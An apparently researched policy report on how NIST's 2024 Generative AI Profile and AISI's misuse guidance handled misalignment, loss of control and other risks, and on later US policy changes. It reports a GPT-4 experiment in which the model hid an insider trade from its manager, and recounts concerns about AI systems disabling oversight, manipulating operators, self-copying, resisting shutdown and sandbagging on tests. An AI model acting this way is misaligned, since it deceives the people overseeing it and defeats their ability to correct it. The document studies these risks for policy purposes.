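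NIST added the evidence rule in July, writing that the profile focuses on risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing. Its example of what this excludes was "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems" (generative AI). It added that future updates might include more risks, and elsewhere it promised revisions as "empirical evidence indicates additional risks". So NIST did not conclude that the excluded risks were unreal or unimportant.

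Miller connected the focus on current risks with NIST's remarks that risks are hard to estimate when developers reveal little about their training data and the science of AI safety is immature. That difficulty may have been a reason for that focus, but NIST had made the same remarks in April, when the text still mentioned misalignment.

### The missing end of a definition

Section 3(k) of Biden's 2023 order defines a dual-use foundation model by its technology and the danger it poses. Such a model learns from broad data, generally through self-supervision (without people labelling the examples), contains at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in many contexts. The order gives three examples of the danger: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, and the evasion of human control through "deception or obfuscation".

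NIST quoted only the first part in both the April and July versions. It ended the quotation with a full stop after "wide range of contexts", where the order has a semicolon and continues. A reader who knows the order only from this footnote would not learn that Biden had mentioned loss of control.

The shortened definition also covers far more models. A language model with tens of billions of parameters can fit its technical description whether or not the model is dangerous. SIIA (2024), the software and information trade association, raised a related question about whether Biden had meant his definition to include all foundation models.

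NIST probably did not shorten the quotation to hide the third example. It cut all three examples, yet the profile still has entries for the other two, CBRN weapons and hacking. NIST also shortened the quotation in April, in the same document that discussed deceptive AI. A simpler explanation is that NIST wanted to describe the kind of technology the profile covers, and most generative AI that organisations use does not seriously threaten national security.

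All three of Biden's examples seem to have influenced the April list anyway. He wrote of lowering the barrier of entry to CBRN weapons, and NIST of "lowered barriers to entry" to CBRN information. Both wrote of the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in computer systems. Biden's "deception or obfuscation" resembles NIST's "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors", and this is the strongest evidence of a link because "obfuscating" is an unusual word for this purpose. If NIST was drawing on the order, then in July it kept what it had taken from the first two examples and removed what it had taken from the third.

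### Requests before the draft

Several organisations had raised this kind of risk in their answers to NIST's December 2023 request for information. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, described its speciality as "evasion of human control through deception or obfuscation" and cited section 3(k) of the order. OpenAI told NIST that it tracked model autonomy as well as CBRN and cyber threats. IAPS, a think tank, grouped the same three dangers together in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, and wanted NIST to recommend that developers keep incident-response plans for all three and set thresholds for using them.

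Apollo also explained how it tested for deception. In a 2023 experiment, its researchers had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company. The model received an insider tip, traded on it despite having been told that management disapproved, and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. Nobody had instructed it to deceive. The experiment is therefore better evidence than Hubinger's that deception can appear unprompted, though the researchers had designed the situation to put the model under pressure.

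Apollo Research tested for some alternative explanations. The model had a scratchpad where it could write out its reasoning before acting. The researchers worried that the scratchpad might lead the model to play a deceptive character, as if it were writing a story, so they ran the test without one as well. They also varied the wording of the prompts and the strength of the safeguards.

Apollo openly acknowledged the limits of such tests. It called the field young and wrote that nobody yet knew how far a result would generalise, even between closely related capabilities such as manipulation and deception. It also pointed out that a test might find no dangerous behaviour either because the model is safe or because the test is bad. These limits are reasons to doubt the positive findings, but also reasons not to be reassured by a lack of findings.

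### Responses to the draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with AI that could become smarter than humans, made the most detailed case for adding to NIST's list of risks. In *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024), MIRI welcomed NIST's attention to CBRN weapons and information security, and recommended a thirteenth risk, "Misalignment", to cover systems whose objectives, actions or behaviour do not match human values, intentions or expectations.

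MIRI gave two reasons for separating misalignment from human-AI configuration. The first was that the two problems need different tests and precautions. Training a company's staff not to trust a chatbot too much, for example, will do little about a model that pursues the wrong goal. The second was that misalignment can cause harm even when nobody is interacting with the system. A program left to work overnight on a company's computers could do damage before anyone looks at it.

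MIRI gave sycophancy, in which language models tell users what they seem to want to hear, as an example from existing systems. Its more serious examples concerned highly capable future systems, which might disable security software to escape oversight, manipulate the people in charge of them, or secretly copy themselves to another computer. MIRI expected such behaviour partly because some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. For instance, a system can't complete a long task if someone switches it off, so it may resist being switched off even though nobody gave it that aim.

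MIRI conceded that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the capabilities needed to do serious harm in this way, and that the risks "may seem speculative", but said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already monitoring them. The monitoring shows that well-informed companies took the possibility seriously, but it is indirect evidence of the risks, since a company can monitor a danger without having found any sign of it.

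MIRI's suggested actions were more concrete. Red-teamers should test a powerful system as if it were an opponent trying to defeat its safeguards. Evaluators should check whether a model can evade or manipulate their tests, and whether the people operating it understand what it is doing. Before continuing to develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, a developer should make an affirmative case that it is safe. MIRI also wanted protocols for switching systems off despite economic pressure to keep them running. It warned organisations not to assume that hard-to-measure risks are small.

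The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favours AI legislation, went further in an article published about a week after the draft. It argued that no list of harms from generative AI is complete without "takeover risk", the risk that AI systems permanently escape human control and pursue their own goals at people's expense. The center reasoned that a plan is a kind of text, so a model that can imitate essays can also imitate plans, which an AI agent can then carry out. It expected agents to become as common as chatbots within a few years.

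That was a good argument for covering agents, and the forecast has proved fairly accurate. It was a weaker argument for covering takeover. Writing a plausible plan is much easier than carrying one out against people who are trying to stop it, and the center described no experiment or incident in which an AI system had come close to doing so. It based much of its case on the advantages that AI agents would have over people, such as being able to copy themselves in minutes, while raising a person takes at least 18 years. Those are reasons to expect a future risk, and in July NIST said it would not consider speculative risks of that kind.

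In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues at GovAI (2024) proposed adding six risks to the profile: labour automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. They described loss of control as people losing "meaningful control" over the development and actions of increasingly autonomous systems. They cited Hubinger's and Apollo's experiments under persuasion and deception.

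Murray and colleagues also objected to how NIST had grouped different risks under the human-AI configuration entry. An employee who distrusts a useful system and a model that deceives its users cause different harms and need different remedies, so an organisation can't easily manage them as one risk. They suggested defining the risks more narrowly.

NIST's published list of commenters on the draft also includes Apollo Research, METR, FAR AI, Conjecture, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and UC Berkeley. Several of them work mainly on loss of control and may well have raised it, but the list does not show whether they did.

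### MIRI's wording and NIST's

MIRI asked NIST to add a new risk and proposed what human-AI configuration should still cover once misalignment was removed from it. The table compares its proposal with NIST's two definitions.

| Element | April draft | MIRI's proposal | July final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified distrust of AI ("algorithmic aversion") | Included | Included | Included |
| Automation bias or over-reliance | Included | Included | Included |
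| Treating AI as human | "anthropomorphization" | "inappropriate anthropomorphism" | "inappropriately anthropomorphizing" |
| Emotional entanglement | Included | Included | Included |
| Misaligned or mis-specified goals | Included | Moved to a new risk | Removed |
| Deceptive behaviour by AI systems | Included | Moved to a new risk | Removed |
| Abuse and misuse by people | Included | Left out | Removed |

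NIST's final definition has exactly the same elements as MIRI's. Both use the word "inappropriate", although NIST had already used "inappropriately" about anthropomorphism elsewhere in the draft. MIRI's comment is dated 1 June, early enough to have influenced the final text.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. MIRI took every element of its list from NIST's draft, so anyone who deleted the same three items would have produced nearly the same list. GovAI made a similar comment. NIST may also have decided independently to limit the entry to people's reactions to AI, since the entry's name suggests that scope. NIST moved the words about abuse and misuse to a general paragraph on the sources of risk, which looks like routine editing.

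NIST may therefore have narrowed the entry exactly as MIRI proposed. But MIRI wanted misalignment taken out of that entry so that it could have its own, and NIST left the subject off the list altogether. NIST moved hateful content from the bias entry to another one, and it could have done the same with misalignment, for instance by adding a sentence on mis-specified goals to an existing entry.

### Possible explanations

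The evidence rule is the explanation that best fits the timing, since NIST introduced it in the same revision. Its wording also reads a little like a reply to the frontier-risk groups. MIRI wrote that the danger would grow as systems became more capable and admitted that this might seem speculative, and NIST then excluded speculative risks of more advanced systems. But the rule doesn't mention MIRI or any other group. NIST could have adopted the rule first and cut the text to comply, or cut the text for other reasons and written the rule afterwards.

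Even if the rule came first, it justifies only some of the cuts. Takeover by AI was speculative in 2024, but badly specified goals and sycophancy affected existing systems, and researchers had studied both. The customer-service example does not depend on future advances in AI.

The working group's limited remit is a less convincing explanation. NIST says that the suggested actions mainly address the group's four topics, which might explain the lack of actions against misalignment. But the remit doesn't explain why NIST deleted the subject from a risk description after the group had helped to produce the draft. Testing a model for deception before release would also have fitted easily within the remit.

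NIST may have expected the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which it had set up after the 2023 order, to deal with the most severe risks. This would have made sense because AISI specialised in advanced models. However, the institute's first draft guidance on such models was about misuse. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (September 2024) acknowledged this focus on malicious actors and noted that guidance on accidents and misalignment was still needed. Even if NIST had planned to hand the subject over, AISI had not yet taken it up. NIST also kept CBRN in the profile although AISI was covering it, so it evidently did not see overlap with the institute as a reason to drop a risk.

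Commenters disagreed about how to organise the list of risks. SIIA and EPIC wanted NIST to tie the risks more closely to its general framework, while MIRI and GovAI wanted more entries. Given this conflicting advice and less than eight weeks between the comment deadline and publication, NIST's easiest choice was to keep the existing twelve risks.

NIST added no entry for any of the risks that these groups proposed, including EPIC's data degradation and all six of GovAI's suggestions. There was already evidence for two of GovAI's six, election interference and labour automation. The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire were direct evidence of attempted election interference, and NIST itself wrote that many studies had projected AI's effects on the workforce, though fewer had examined generative AI. Lack of evidence therefore doesn't explain why elections, at least, got no entry. NIST seems to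 have been unwilling to lengthen the list for anyone, so the missing misalignment entry is less surprising than the deleted sentences.

The most plausible account has two parts. NIST limited human-AI configuration to the ways people respond to AI, perhaps because MIRI and GovAI had pointed out that the entry mixed unlike things. This took misalignment out of the entry, but NIST did not want to create a new one for it, and the evidence rule gave it a principle for leaving the subject out. If this is right, MIRI and GovAI, two of the groups most worried about misalignment, helped to remove it. This is an inference from the texts and their dates, and NIST's staff may have had other reasons.

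### Was the rule applied evenly?

NIST did not apply the rule to every prediction, and three of its entries include passages about systems or uses that did not yet exist. The CBRN entry is partly about capabilities that existing tools lacked. In the information integrity entry, NIST warns that future models trained on new types of data could create additional disinformation threats. In the information security entry, it describes AI assistants that sophisticated attackers "might" develop.

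The comparison with CBRN is the most awkward for NIST. The studies it cited on CBRN had found that chatbots gave little or no added help, while the experiment on deception had a clear positive result. Both risks have "an existing empirical evidence base" if the phrase only means that researchers have studied the question, but the case for CBRN is weaker if it means that they have found a substantial danger.

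NIST has a reasonable defence. By 2024, people had already used chemical and biological weapons, so such attacks were clearly possible. It was uncertain how much AI would add to the risk, but researchers could study this by comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. No AI system had permanently escaped human control, and researchers had no similar way to estimate how likely that was. Hubinger and colleagues had shown that one possible safeguard could fail, but several other things would have to happen before such a failure led to a catastrophe.

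A list of risks also needs some standard for what to include. If NIST had included loss of control because of its possible severity, it would have had trouble excluding other disasters with no more evidence behind them. Also, most of the profile's readers buy their models from other companies. A hospital can compare a chatbot's answers for different groups of patients, but it has no realistic way to find a hidden trigger in the underlying model.

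This is a good argument against a separate entry on takeover in 2024, but a much weaker one for deleting the April text, which was modest and did not predict takeover. A hospital may not be able to look for hidden triggers, but it can check whether its scheduling system is optimizing for the right target. It is also unclear why the hospital's limited expertise should count against including misalignment but not CBRN risks, which it is just as poorly equipped to test for.

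MIRI's warning about hard-to-measure risks shows why the deletion could also mislead readers. An organisation that works through the twelve entries may assume that anything missing is negligible, even though NIST writes in its overview that some risks are unknown or difficult to estimate. One sentence naming misalignment as a risk with limited evidence would have reduced this danger. NIST had such a sentence in April and could have kept it and stated more clearly what Hubinger's experiment did and did not show.

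### What has changed since 2024

Researchers at UC Berkeley have filled some of the gap with a separate profile for general-purpose AI. It supplements the AI RMF, and they update it annually, according to Apollo Research's *Our work advancing scientific understanding to foster an effective international evaluation ecosystem*. Apollo has taken part in that work. The 2025 edition incorporates actions and resources from NIST's Generative AI Profile and expands the treatment of manipulation and deception.

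They also wrote more about situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, and about *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that recognises a test for dangerous capabilities could hide them by sandbagging, and its developer might then release it without the necessary safeguards.

The Berkeley profile puts this material under Map 5.1 and Govern 2.1, two existing subcategories of the AI RMF. NIST could therefore have given advice on deception without changing its framework. But the Berkeley profile has a narrower audience than NIST's, mainly developers of the most general models, who can do much more about sandbagging than a hospital or a bank can. It also doesn't have the standing of a document from a federal agency.

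The agent incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 would probably satisfy the evidence rule for misaligned behaviour, because real systems acted against their developers' intentions outside a simulation. The incidents were serious enough that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, submitted written testimony on them to the US Senate in September 2026. But they are not evidence that people have permanently lost control of an AI system, so NIST could still exclude takeover under the same rule.

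## Why did national-security risks also get their own institute and guidance?

National-security risks got separate guidance mainly because Biden's 2023 order had assigned NIST to write both a companion to the AI RMF and guidelines to help developers test and manage powerful models. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory handled the companion, which became the profile, and the new AI Safety Institute (AISI) took on the guidelines. AISI then limited its first guidance to deliberate misuse by people, a limit the order had not required, so loss of control fell outside that document as well.

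### Two tasks and two teams

The Department of Commerce announced AISI on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, which does not mention an institute. AISI's remit was wider than national security. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) describes the institute's job as developing guidelines and safety mechanisms for the responsible design, development, deployment, use and governance of advanced AI. The laboratory and the institute, which NIST had since renamed, were still separate programmes in a NIST presentation (2026).

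AISI also had a consortium for outside advice. It started in 2024 with about 200 partners and grew to about 280, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Its members included EPIC, GovAI and the Federation of American Scientists, which all commented on AISI's guidance. NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, so these groups' written comments may be only part of what they told the institute.

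NIST released AISI's draft, NIST AI 800-1, on 26 July 2024, the same day as the final profile. It accepted comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024).

The two documents have different readers, which is a good practical reason to have both, whatever one thinks of the risks AISI chose to cover. NIST wrote the profile for anyone who builds, buys or uses generative AI, while AISI wrote mainly for the companies that first develop a large model. Only those companies can decide what goes into the training data or who may download the weights. A bank that rents a chatbot has little use for advice on protecting weights, because it doesn't hold them.

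### How the misuse guidance works

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) sets seven objectives for developers: to anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, deploy the model only when the risk is under control, respond to misuse after deployment, and be open about all of this. Under each objective, it lists practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and records that a developer could share as evidence.

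Suppose a company is about to train a model and worries that a small group could use it to make a pathogen. The company first writes a *threat profile*, which names the kind of attacker, the task they would attempt and the model's ability that would help them. It then estimates how much the model would help compared with the other tools the group could use. The RAND study of planned biological attacks, which AISI cited on this point, made a similar comparison.

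Before training begins, the company predicts the new model's abilities from those of similar models and decides how much risk it will accept. It also considers whether the model's weights could be stolen, since safeguards on a website will not stop someone who has copied them. If the risk of theft is too high, AISI recommends adjusting or halting development until the company has dealt with it.

Once the model exists, the company can start with quick tests. A model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task probably can't do the real one. If the model passes, or the result is unclear, the company moves on to slower and more precise tests. It also brings in a red team, preferably of independent experts, to try to get around the safeguards. Under AISI's fairly demanding standard, the company should check that a well-resourced red team has failed before concluding that attackers are unlikely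 to succeed. Real attackers may have more time than the testers, so the company can compensate by giving the testers extra access or an easier task.

AISI acknowledged that the link between a measured ability and actual harm is often unclear, and that there were few good ways to test safeguards under realistic conditions. It also let each company set its own limit for acceptable risk. A careless developer could therefore choose a high limit, stay within it and claim to have followed the guidance.

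### Why loss of control fell outside

AISI defined misuse risk as the risk "that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". It put bias, discrimination and hallucination outside the document's scope and referred readers to the AI RMF and the profile for guidance on other risks. In an endnote, it also excluded "accidental AI harms to public safety".

Unlike the profile, AISI's guidance quotes Biden's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, including the part about evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". But when its introduction lists examples of misuse, it says that models might "aid deception and obfuscation", which describes the model as a tool that helps a person deceive others. Biden's phrase can also mean that the model itself escapes oversight, which is outside the scope of a document about deliberate misuse.

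Some of AISI's advice, such as measuring dangerous abilities and being prepared to halt development, would also help guard against loss of control. The method as a whole fits that risk badly, though, because it starts with a malicious person. If a model pursues the wrong goal by itself, there is no attacker to describe in a threat profile. AISI's testing recommendations also do not include checking whether a model is deliberately hiding its abilities.

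Therefore, in late July 2024, neither new document offered NIST's advice on misalignment. AISI's reference to the profile linked, almost certainly by mistake, to the April draft, which still mentioned misalignment.

AISI did not explain why it began with misuse. It may have done so because cybersecurity and weapons control had already given developers and governments some experience in thinking about attackers. AISI may also have planned to cover accidents later.

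### EPIC's objection

In its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (9 September 2024), EPIC objected to the exclusion of bias. It argued that bias and other "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and technology interact, are themselves misuse risks. EPIC said that attackers can exploit a model's biases to reconstruct parts of the model or its training data. They can also introduce bias on purpose, for instance into a financial model, where it might change what customers buy and sell and so destabilise markets. EPIC added that bias can distort the tests developers use to find misuse.

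EPIC made a similar argument about privacy. Models can memorise personal data, and developers cannot easily remove it afterwards. In a *membership inference attack*, someone studies a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, a successful attack could reveal that a person was a patient there. Developers can add random noise to protect individuals, but EPIC pointed out that adding it in only one part of the process leaves other attacks possible or makes the model less accurate. EPIC wanted AISI to refer to privacy under all seven objectives, and to add data breaches and bias attacks to the known forms of misuse.

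These examples show that bias and private data can matter to an attacker, but not that discrimination in general is misuse. The usual civil-rights concern is discrimination that nobody has to intend, such as a hiring system rejecting older applicants because of patterns in its training data. AISI could have accepted all of EPIC's technical examples and still left this kind of discrimination for the profile to address.

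AISI's own definition provides a better argument for EPIC's position. An employer who asks a model to invent respectable reasons for rejecting applicants of one religion is deliberately misusing it to cause harm. Yet AISI excluded discrimination without distinguishing deliberate cases from accidental ones. The reason can't be that discrimination harms individuals, because AISI included intimate images made without consent, which also do.

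The case for a narrow document is that different problems need different work. Securing a data centre does not make a model fairer, and a team trained to anticipate terrorist misuse may be poor at noticing that a chatbot misunderstands a dialect. NIST had also just published the profile, which gave advice on bias, and a second set of instructions could have repeated or contradicted that advice.

But separating the subjects made it easier to give them unequal attention. In its next draft, AISI added a 16-page appendix on chemical and biological misuse, nearly half the length of the profile's tables of actions for all twelve risks. AISI's document was for specialists and could reasonably go into more detail, but NIST had no matching document for specialists in discrimination by generative AI.

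### What other commenters wanted

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at GovAI thought AISI had not made clear which models it meant. They estimated that at least 180 publicly released models had the size and training to meet the technical part of Biden's definition, but believed that few, if any, posed serious risks at that time. They suggested naming some models as likely to be covered, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some as unlikely, such as those that handle only images.

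They also wanted AISI to rely less on *risk thresholds*, which combine the probability of a harm with its severity. A company might decide, for example, to accept no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It would then need to estimate that chance, which nobody could do with much confidence in 2024. A *capability threshold* ties specific precautions to something easier to test, such as whether the model can guide a novice through a dangerous procedure.

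Schuett and colleagues made two other requests that were more relevant to loss of control, though they presented both as improvements to guidance on misuse. They wanted developers of the most capable models to prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer that had to argue for a system's overall safety could not easily ignore accidents. Schuett and colleagues also wanted advice on monitoring AI agents, which can pursue complex goals with little human instruction.

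METR asked for more guidance on *capability elicitation* and stronger safeguards, according to the aggregator PulseAugur's *METR suggests NIST expand guidance on AI misuse risk for foundation models*. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Without it, an evaluator may conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability that a more persistent user would find. AISI's draft already advised testers to allow for this risk of underestimation and cited METR's work on the subject.

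The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which works on science policy, was more positive. Its *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* praised AISI's lists of records as more thorough than those in any comparable guidance. AISI advised companies in one place to plan to "adjust" their strategies if risks became unacceptable, and in another to "adjust or halt" development. But FAS wanted the stronger wording throughout, and criteria for deciding when a risk has become unmanageable. It noted that the AI RMF already advises organisations to stop development safely in the most serious cases.

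FAS also wanted AISI's guidance to refer developers to specific actions in the profile, including those on documenting how they select training data. It recommended involving people with relevant personal experience, as well as technical experts, in measuring misuse. That would have brought some of the civil-rights groups' approach into the security guidance without adding discrimination to its list of risks.

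Industry worried about advice that nobody yet knew how to follow, and SIIA suggested that AISI label a practice "aspirational" where technical guidance was missing. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked AISI to consider networks of AI agents, through which misuse could spread, and asked for a way to report incidents after deployment. AISI had already recommended reporting to public incident databases, so the Center probably wanted something more formal.

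### The second draft

AISI published a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. The institute had received comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The table compares the two versions.

| | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Deliberate misuse | Deliberate misuse |
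| Accidental harm | Excluded | Excluded |
| Bias, discrimination and hallucination | Named as outside the scope | No longer named |
| "Deception and obfuscation" as an example of misuse | Included | Removed |
| Third objective | "Manage the risks of model theft" | "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)" |
| Advice for others besides developers | Brief | A section covering eight groups, from cloud providers to the public |
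| Appendices on particular dangers | None | Chemical and biological misuse; cyber misuse |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) also cited a new source of authority, a national-security memorandum of 24 October 2024 in which Biden told the institute to issue guidance on risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness" from dual-use models. That wording is again broad enough to include accidents. The institute now described its subject as harm to "public safety or national security", which made the document more explicitly about security, although its definition of misuse had not changed.

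EPIC got very little of what it asked for. AISI stopped listing bias among the excluded subjects, but it still focused on deliberate misuse and added no appendix on bias or privacy, so bias remained excluded in practice.

SIIA was more successful. AISI added a footnote accepting that some objectives might be hard to achieve fully with existing science, which comes close to calling them aspirational. It also added advice for developers of open models. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, which is plausible but is the group's own assessment.

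The most important change in reasoning was a greater emphasis on *marginal risk*, the extra risk that a model adds to what people could already do. FAS had complained that AISI did not mention the idea. The first draft already recommended that companies compare a model with an attacker's alternatives, but AISI now used the term and applied it to the whole document. Like the baseline in the profile's footnote on bias, marginal risk is measured against what would have happened without the system, which protects a developer from blame for facts that anyone can find in a library.

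It can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose five models come out one after another, and each makes a novice 2 percentage points more likely to complete a dangerous task. If each developer compares its model only with the one before, all five will report a small marginal risk, although the models together have raised the novice's chances by 10 points. The comparison works better with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before any of the five came out.

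There is no good evidence that NIST ever finished its misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1. NIST's own pages list it as a second public draft, although a secondary source says NIST finalised it in 2025. NIST last updated those pages in January and February 2025, so they can't show what happened later. But according to ExecutiveGov, NIST still planned to use "Draft NIST AI 800-1" in a later plan for securing AI systems. That plan refers to a NIST publication on attacks against AI from March 2025, so the misuse guidance was apparently still a draft after its second comment period had begun.

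### Did the disputes over NIST affect the profile?

Before AISI published any guidance, people in Congress, the press and, reportedly, NIST itself questioned who was influencing the agency's work on AI. Some suspected that groups worried about distant catastrophes had too much say.

In December 2023, leaders of the House science committee from both parties wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about plans to fund outside research through AISI. They complained that NIST had told them little about how it would choose recipients. They also thought much AI safety research was self-referential and had not faced enough expert criticism. They expected NIST to apply normal scientific standards. Press reports named RAND as an expected recipient. NIST told reporters that it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions.

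That same month, Politico reported that RAND had helped shape the 2023 order, including its reporting requirements for the most powerful models. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists give high priority to preventing AI catastrophes. RAND's spokesman defended its role, saying that think tanks ordinarily share their research with policymakers.

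In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to AISI. At OpenAI, Christiano had helped develop a standard method of training chatbots with human feedback, and he then founded a research group on AI alignment. He had also said publicly that the odds of an AI takeover were substantial. The staff reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat relied on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many people objected. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed him head of AI safety in April and described the institute's new leaders as the best in their fields.

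No evidence shows that any of this affected the profile. The letter from Congress was about AISI's research money, and the profile came from another part of NIST, which did not credit Christiano. If he or others with similar views had shaped the text, it would probably have said more about loss of control after April 2024. NIST removed what little it had on the subject, and AISI left it out of its own guidance while he was its head of AI safety. The criticism could have made NIST more cautious about such risks, but the evidence for that is no stronger.

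RAND's possible influence is harder to dismiss, because the order probably helped to put CBRN weapons on the profile's list. But RAND's reported influence was on the order's reporting requirements, and many people in government and among developers were already worried about CBRN weapons. RAND's clearest contribution to the profile is its published study of biological attacks, which gave little reason for alarm about chatbots.

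## What happened to the profile after the 2025 policy reversal?

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the profile. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF, the framework the profile is based on. NIST was still working on that revision in August 2026, and it still offered the July 2024 profile as its guidance on generative AI. Its newer work was mostly about cybersecurity, chemical and biological dangers, and AI agents, including agents that act against their operators' instructions.

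### From the revocation to the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 order in Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's actions. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he set a new aim for federal policy, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He wanted AI systems to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and he asked for an action plan within 180 days.

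He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He said two White House memoranda on the government's own use of AI needed changing. He did not mention the profile, but the review covered it, so the order of 23 January threatened it more directly than the revocation had.

In March, Wired reported that NIST had changed the terms for members of AISI's research consortium. The new cooperation agreement no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members, and NIST asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". According to Wired, NIST had also dropped passages encouraging work on discriminatory models and on tools for tracking where content comes from. Both subjects are prominent in the profile. The agreement covered only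 the consortium's research, though, and did not change the profile's text.

On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop described as a pivot away from "safety". Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He wanted the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Calling biological risks "demonstrable" went further than NIST had in the profile eleven months earlier, when it wrote that chatbots gave minimal assistance.

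The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. It has three pillars (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security) and aims to remove "bureaucratic red tape", according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST counted more than 90 recommended actions in the plan, over 25 of which name the agency.

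One of these is an instruction for NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST quoted the instruction in that presentation and repeated it in a notice above the online text of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which suggests that it has accepted the task.

### Why the profile outlived the order

When a president revokes an executive order, its instructions to agencies end, but documents the agencies have already finished remain in place until someone withdraws or replaces them. NIST had published the profile almost six months before the revocation and had no remaining duty under that part of the order.

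The profile also had a basis in statute, which a president can't repeal by revoking an order. It applies the AI RMF to one kind of technology, and Congress directed the development of that framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as NIST notes in the framework's summary. The working group was also planning the profile before Biden signed his order, so NIST could have published much the same document without the order.

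Trump's revocation of the 2023 order had more effect on the parts that imposed duties on companies than on the profile, which never required anything. Biden had used the order to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and that requirement lost its basis when the order was revoked.

### Which of the twelve risks the instruction touches

The instruction names the AI RMF, not the profile. If NIST read the instruction literally, it might have little to delete. The AI RMF's executive summary contains none of the three terms, although it says that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", lists the planet among the things AI may harm, and defines sustainability. The clearest match is later, in the category Govern 3, which covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risk.

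Removing the ideas as well as the words would be a much bigger job, because NIST would have to reconsider the AI RMF's Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, and Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. NIST organized the profile's suggested actions under the AI RMF's subcategories, so changing the framework could also disrupt the profile. If NIST deleted Measure 2.12, for example, the profile's advice on measuring a model's energy and water use would sit under a heading that no longer existed in the framework.

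The table shows which of the profile's risks correspond to the three subjects. The last column lists related work that NIST described in its March 2026 presentation.

| Risk in the profile | Touched by the instruction? | Related NIST work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | No | Tests of models' chemical and biological abilities |
| Confabulation | No | None named |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Perhaps, where it concerns stereotypes | None named |
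| Data Privacy | No | Part of a cybersecurity profile for AI |
| Environmental Impacts | Yes ("climate change") | None named |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Yes ("Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion") | None named |
| Human-AI Configuration | No | None named |
| Information Integrity | Yes ("misinformation") | Deepfake detection; tests of Chinese models for state narratives |
| Information Security | No | Tests of hacking ability and of attacks on agents |
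| Intellectual Property | No | Planned advice on stopping others from copying a model through its outputs |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | No | None named, apart from deepfake detection |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | No | Supply-chain security in the cybersecurity profile |

CBRN and cyber risks remained priorities. CAISI leads a task force that coordinates model testing across the government. Its members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments responsible for defense, energy and homeland security. NIST's list of the dual-use abilities that CAISI assesses included cyber, chemical and biological ones but left out radiological and nuclear weapons. This narrower list fits the evidence better than the profile's combined CBRN entry, because the main studies had all been about biology.

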